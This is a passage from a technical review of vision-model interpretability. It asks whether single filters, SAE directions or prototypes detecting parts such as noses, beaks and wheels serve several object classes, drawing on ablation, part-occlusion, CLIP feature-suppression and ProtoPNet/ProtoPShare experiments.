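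SAEs are still useful for this question despite the objection, because a tester can check how similar the split directions are. In the example, the two nose directions have a cosine similarity of 0.64 because they share a unit. If they came from unrelated units, the similarity would be close to zero. Training SAEs of several sizes would show whether a nose direction splits, and adding up the strengths of the resulting directions would show how the group responds to each species.

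Knowing whether a direction depends on the part itself would also help. Ro and colleagues point out that a direction named "dog" may respond to the whole animal or only to the texture of its fur. They take two overlapping crops of a photograph, shifted by one patch, and measure how far the direction's activity moves within the area they share. The activity should stay in place if the direction depends on local details, and tends to move if it depends on the wider scene. A nose direction should stay on the nose, but a fur direction should also stay in place, so this test can rule out some candidates but can't confirm one.

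A tester could also use labelled parts instead of SAEs, as Wang and colleagues did for vehicles. The tester would find the weighted sum that best separates cats' noses from other patches, then apply the same weights and threshold to dogs, cows and people. If the other patches come from all kinds of photographs, the sum may give weight to the cat unit as well as the nose unit. If they come only from other parts of cats, the cat unit does not help, so the sum must depend on what distinguishes a nose from the rest of the animal.

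No known study from 2025 or 2026 reports such a test for noses or beaks, or compares how often part directions fire on each species in SAEs of different sizes.

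## Whether one part unit serves several classes in the network's decisions

A filter might fire on the noses of both cats and horses but help the network recognise only cats. The weights leading into the filter determine what it fires on, but its effect on the class scores depends on the later layers, which may give its activations a large positive weight for "cat" and almost none for "horse".

### Setting a filter to zero

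Ablation measures the contribution. The tester sets a unit's activation to zero, leaves the rest of the network unchanged and records how far the score for the correct class falls. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues did this for each of the 256 fifth-layer filters in their AlexNet and each of their 16 object classes. For filter j and a given class, they calculated

δⱼ = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − sᵢʲ)

where n is the number of images of the class, sᵢ is the class's score on image i, and sᵢʲ is the score on the same image with filter j's whole feature map set to zero. If three photographs of cats score 80, 70 and 60 for "cat" with the filter working and 74, 69 and 56 without it, δ is (6 + 1 + 4) / 3, or about 3.7.

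They counted a filter as important for a class if its δ was more than twice the standard deviation of all 256 values for that class. By this rule, seven filters were important for cars, and the average over the 16 classes was nine. Altogether, 105 different filters were important for at least one class. (PASCAL-Part also has 105 parts, but that is a coincidence.)

Sixteen classes with nine filters each make about 144 pairs of class and filter, spread over 105 filters, so each filter serves 1.4 classes on average. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that classes share few of these filters and that the network relies on a handful of specialised ones for each class.

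That conclusion needs a comparison with chance. If each class had drawn its nine filters at random from the 256, the draws would have covered about 112 different filters. The actual figure of 105 means slightly more overlap than that, so the count gives no sign that training kept the classes apart. The average also doesn't show how the overlap is distributed. The total would be 105 if 39 filters were important for two classes each and 66 for one, but also if three filters were important for 14 classes each and the other 102 for one.

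### Part filters that fire without mattering much

The ablation results can be compared with the names that annotators gave the same filters after viewing the ten images in a class that activated each filter most strongly.

| What the annotators saw | All filters | Filters important for the class |
|---|---|---|
| A semantic part | 7% | 40% |
| Background | 3% | 4% |
| Something else, such as a colour or a piece of a part | 10% | 30% |
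| No common concept | 78% | 18% |

Part filters are nearly six times as common among the important filters as among all filters. This is good evidence that the network uses parts to recognise objects. It may also explain why earlier researchers, who looked at a few striking filters, thought part detectors were more common than they are.

Filters often fire on a part without being important to the class. In an average class, about 18 filters have a part name, but only about four of these are among the nine important filters. The other 14 or so also fire on a part of that class, at least in their strongest images, but removing any one of them makes little difference to the class's score. A wheel filter could be one of the four for bicycles and one of the 14 for buses. Many filters could therefore fire on parts of several classes even if few are important to more than one.

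The test may also undercount shared use. The average score before ablation was 69.2, which suggests that the scores are probabilities in per cent, and the probability of one class also depends on the totals for its rivals. Suppose the totals that the network converts into probabilities are 5 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 3 for "car", which gives "cat" a probability of 67%. If a filter contributes 2 to "cat" alone, removing it lowers that probability to 21%. If it contributes 2 to both "cat" and "dog", removing it also lowers the total for "dog", and the probability of "cat" falls only to 42%. The filter adds the same amount to "cat" in both cases, but removing it lowers the probability about half as much when the filter is shared. A filter that contributes a little to each of ten classes could miss the cut-off in all of them.

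### When other filters make up for the loss

A more general objection to ablation is that other units may compensate for the one removed. If several filters detect noses, removing one leaves the others to supply the same evidence, so testing them one at a time will make each appear unimportant.

A simple case shows how large this error can be. Suppose a network chooses between "cat" and "car", its score for "cat" is 10 points higher, and three nose filters each contribute 3 of those points. Removing one filter lowers the probability of "cat" only from 99.995% to 99.91%, so each filter seems to be worth less than a tenth of a percentage point, but removing all three lowers it to 73%.

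The reply is to remove filters in groups, which Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also did.

| Filters set to zero | Average fall in the class score | Score left, out of 69.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The important ones (about 9) | 48.6 | 20.6 |
| All the others (about 247) | 28.8 | 40.4 |

Removing the nine filters lowered the score by more than two-thirds, so the other 247 were not good backups for them. The falls from removing each group separately add up to 77.4, which is more than the whole score, so each group's contribution seems to depend partly on the other's. If the groups backed each other up, removing either one alone would tend to lower the score only a little, and removing both would lower it a lot.

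This answers the objection for the nine filters as a group, but not for any particular part. The 247 could still include several nose filters, each with a negligible δ because the others compensate when it is removed. To test whether noses matter to several classes, a tester would have to remove all the nose filters together, then compare the drops for cats, dogs and cows with those from removing the same number of filters at random.

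### Blacking out the part

Another way to avoid the backup problem is to remove the part from the image, so that no filter can detect it directly. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used the same formula, with sᵢʲ now the score on image i with part j blacked out, and averaged only over images that contained the part.

For cats, the head was very important and the torso less so, while for horses, the torso was very important and the legs mattered somewhat. Likewise, most of the filters with the largest effect on "cat" fired on parts of the head, while those for "horse" tended to fire on the body and legs, and very few fired on the head. Size does not explain the result for cats, since a cat's torso usually covers at least as much of the picture as its head when both are in view.

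Vehicles showed similar contrasts. Doors and wheels mattered most for cars, while windows mattered most for buses. The wheel was the only important part for bicycles.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues offer two explanations. A network can rely on a part only if the part is usually visible. The photographs of horses and cows usually show the whole animal, but many of the cat and dog photographs are close-ups that cut off the body. A part is also more useful if it varies little within the class, as the torso does in horses but not in dogs, whose torsos vary with breed and size.

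Both explanations concern the classes and their photographs rather than what a filter can detect. A general head filter could fire equally well on cats and horses and still be more useful for identifying cats.

Blacking out parts and ablating filters in the same experiment would show whether one filter serves several classes. Suppose blacking out cats' noses lowers the score for "cat" by 20 points, but by only 5 when a certain filter is set to zero. About 15 of the 20 points then depend on that filter. If blacking out dogs' noses lowers the score for "dog" by 12 points with the filter active and 4 with it set to zero, the filter serves both classes. If the score falls by 12 points in both cases, the filter's response to dogs' noses does not affect the decision, even if it fires on every one. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues ran the two tests separately, so their results do not show how much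 of each fall depends on a given filter.

### Suppressing a bird's markings inside CLIP

Stevens and colleagues intervened on directions rather than single units, using an SAE trained on layer 11 of a 12-layer CLIP vision transformer to find the directions. They also trained a simple classifier on top of CLIP to identify 200 bird species, and it was right 79.9% of the time.

For each test photograph, the researchers chose a direction that was strong on one of the bird's markings, such as the blue of a blue jay's wing. They lowered that direction's strength, rebuilt the activations, ran the rest of the model and checked whether the predicted species had changed. They published four examples.

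| Species in the photograph | Direction suppressed | New prediction | How the new species differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | Blue feathers | Clark's nutcracker | No blue plumage |
| Tropical kingbird | Yellow feathers | Gray kingbird | Grey chest instead of yellow |
| Canada warbler | Black necklace on the chest | Wilson's warbler | No necklace |
| Purple finch | Red feathers | Field sparrow | No red, but similar wing bars |

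An SAE never rebuilds activations perfectly, and its errors alone could change a prediction. Stevens and colleagues therefore calculated the error for the unaltered photograph and added it back after the intervention, so the new activations differed from the originals only in the suppressed direction. They also kept CLIP and the classifier fixed, so retraining could not have caused any change in the predictions.

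They do not report what happens when they suppress a random direction by the same amount. A gray kingbird is a likely second choice for a photograph of a tropical kingbird, so almost any damage to the activations might switch the network's answer to gray kingbird. They also give no success rate. The four cases show that such an intervention can work, but not how often, because a person found them by looking for promising directions in an interactive tool.

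The paper mentions beak shape as something the method can manipulate, but all four examples concern colour or pattern, and each involves one photograph of one species. Many of the 200 species have yellow feathers. If suppressing the "yellow feathers" direction lowered the scores of most of these species, that would be direct evidence that one direction serves many classes. The same experiment with a beak direction would test whether this is also true of parts.

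The paper's closest example of shared use comes from another task, labelling every region of a street scene with DINOv2. Suppressing a direction for cars removed both the cars and a van from the labelled scene. But this direction represents whole vehicles rather than their parts, and the model may already have labelled the van as a car.

### Classifying birds by comparison with examples

In an ordinary classifier, researchers have to infer from experiments which classes a unit serves, but some networks are designed to make this visible. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which identifies a bird by comparing regions of the photograph with learned examples called prototypes. It has ten prototypes for each of 200 species and bases its decision only on these comparisons.

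ProtoPNet starts with the convolutional layers of an existing network, which turn a photograph into a 7 by 7 grid with a list of activations at each position. Each prototype is a list of the same length. If d is the distance between the two lists, the similarity at that position is

log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a very small constant. The similarity is close to zero when the lists are far apart and large when they nearly match. The network keeps the highest value anywhere on the grid, multiplies it by a weight for each species and adds up the results. For one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the similarity was 3.95 with a prototype for that species' head and 1.45 with one for the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

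Training has three stages:

1. The program adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes. Each prototype has a fixed weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other.
2. It replaces each prototype with the closest list of activations from a training photograph of the same species, so that every prototype corresponds to a real image region.
3. It adjusts the final weights and pushes the negative ones towards zero.

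The first stage of training discourages species from sharing prototypes. A penalty and the negative weights both raise the error when part of a bird comes close to another species' prototype. A prototype for an eye that many sparrows have in common would therefore increase the error, even if it detected eyes perfectly. Chen and colleagues designed ProtoPNet to tie each prototype to one class, so its prototypes are not evidence about what an ordinary network would learn.

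An optional pruning step also works against sharing, because it removes prototypes whose closest matches come from a mixture of species. Chen and colleagues say these prototypes usually show background. In *ProtoPShare*, Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020) found that about 30% of the discarded prototypes showed meaningful parts of birds.

### What sharing does to accuracy

ProtoPShare merges such prototypes instead of deleting them. It begins with a trained ProtoPNet and measures how differently two prototypes, p and q, respond to the training photographs:

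difference = Σ (g(x, p) − g(x, q))²

The response g(x, p) is the highest similarity between prototype p and any position in photograph x. When the difference between the responses of p and another prototype q is small, the program deletes p, lets p's species use q instead and adds p's weights to q's. After each round of merging, it readjusts the final weights. Comparing responses can match prototypes even when their lists of activations are far apart, as they often are because the original training pushes different species' prototypes away from each other.

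The table gives the percentage of birds that each version identified correctly. The first two columns of results come from Chen and colleagues, and the last two from Rymarczyk and colleagues, who gave both small versions the same number of prototypes.

| Convolutional layers from | Ordinary network | ProtoPNet, up to 2,000 prototypes | Small ProtoPNet, no sharing | ProtoPShare | Prototypes in the small versions |
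|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 82.3 | 79.2 | 72.6 | 74.7 | 400 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 71.5 | 73.6 | 1,000 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 46.2 | 74.7 | 1,000 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2 | 80.1 | 70.8 | 76.5 | 600 |

Cutting the number of prototypes lowered accuracy, and sharing prototypes between species recovered some of the loss. With ResNet-34, 400 shared prototypes were 2.1 points more accurate than two separate ones per species, but 4.5 points less accurate than the full set. The much larger gain from sharing with DenseNet-121 is doubtful, because halving the number of prototypes per species lowered that network's accuracy by 34 points, compared with about 7 for ResNet-152. Training may have failed in the DenseNet-121 run with fewer prototypes.

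Accuracy also depends on how species come to share prototypes. When Rymarczyk and colleagues let all the species use all 400 prototypes from the start, accuracy with ResNet-34 fell to 68.3%.

A later design by the same group avoided the loss. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) describes ProtoPool, which gives each species up to ten slots. Training determines which prototype from a common pool fills each slot. With 202 prototypes for 200 species, ProtoPool reached 80.3% accuracy using ResNet-34, compared with 79.5% for a ProtoPNet with 1,655 prototypes. One prototype per species would hardly be enough to tell the birds apart without sharing, so this is fairly strong evidence that shared prototypes can support accurate decisions. But ProtoPool also changed the similarity formula to favour features confined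 to a small area, which may account for some of its accuracy.

Small differences between these figures mean little. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, point out that researchers used the test photographs, rather than a separate set, to monitor the training of ProtoPNet and its successors, which can make the reported accuracy too high.

### Whether the prototypes are parts

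Chen and colleagues found the image regions closest to some of their prototypes. One prototype matched the heads of black-footed albatrosses, another the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers, and a third the feet of gulls. They say the regions closest to a prototype generally show the same thing, but they did not check this against labelled parts by counting hits and false alarms, and none of these three prototypes matched beaks.

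In ProtoPShare, one prototype replaced 18 prototypes from 17 species, and Rymarczyk and colleagues describe their shared feature as a belly brighter than the wings. This is a clear case of one detector serving many classes, since its weights connect it to all of them. However, it detects a contrast between two parts rather than a belly as such.

Rymarczyk and colleagues also asked 57 people which looked more consistent, pairs of prototypes that were similar by their method's measure or pairs whose activations were closest. People chose the method's pairs in 195 of 285 answers and the other pairs in 61. This supports the method of merging, but two prototypes can look consistent because both show yellow feathers, even if one shows the breast and the other the wing.

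*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype-based networks, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its final layer is simple, its decisions depend only on prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. Carmichael and colleagues dispute the third, arguing that the prototypes correspond to the entire image and that the heatmaps and boxes drawn around heads and wings are misleading.

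ProtoPNet enlarges its 7 by 7 grid to the size of the photograph, so each position appears to represent a square 32 pixels wide, although its receptive field is much larger. A prototype that peaks on the head could therefore be responding partly to the colour of the tail. The boxes may often be roughly right, since the centre of the receptive field usually has the most influence, but the heatmap cannot show when they are wrong.

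Covering the beak in photographs of every species with a large weight on a supposed beak prototype would test whether the prototype detects beaks and whether the network uses it to classify those species. But the results would not show whether one detector can work for both beaks and muzzles, because the classes in these experiments are all birds.
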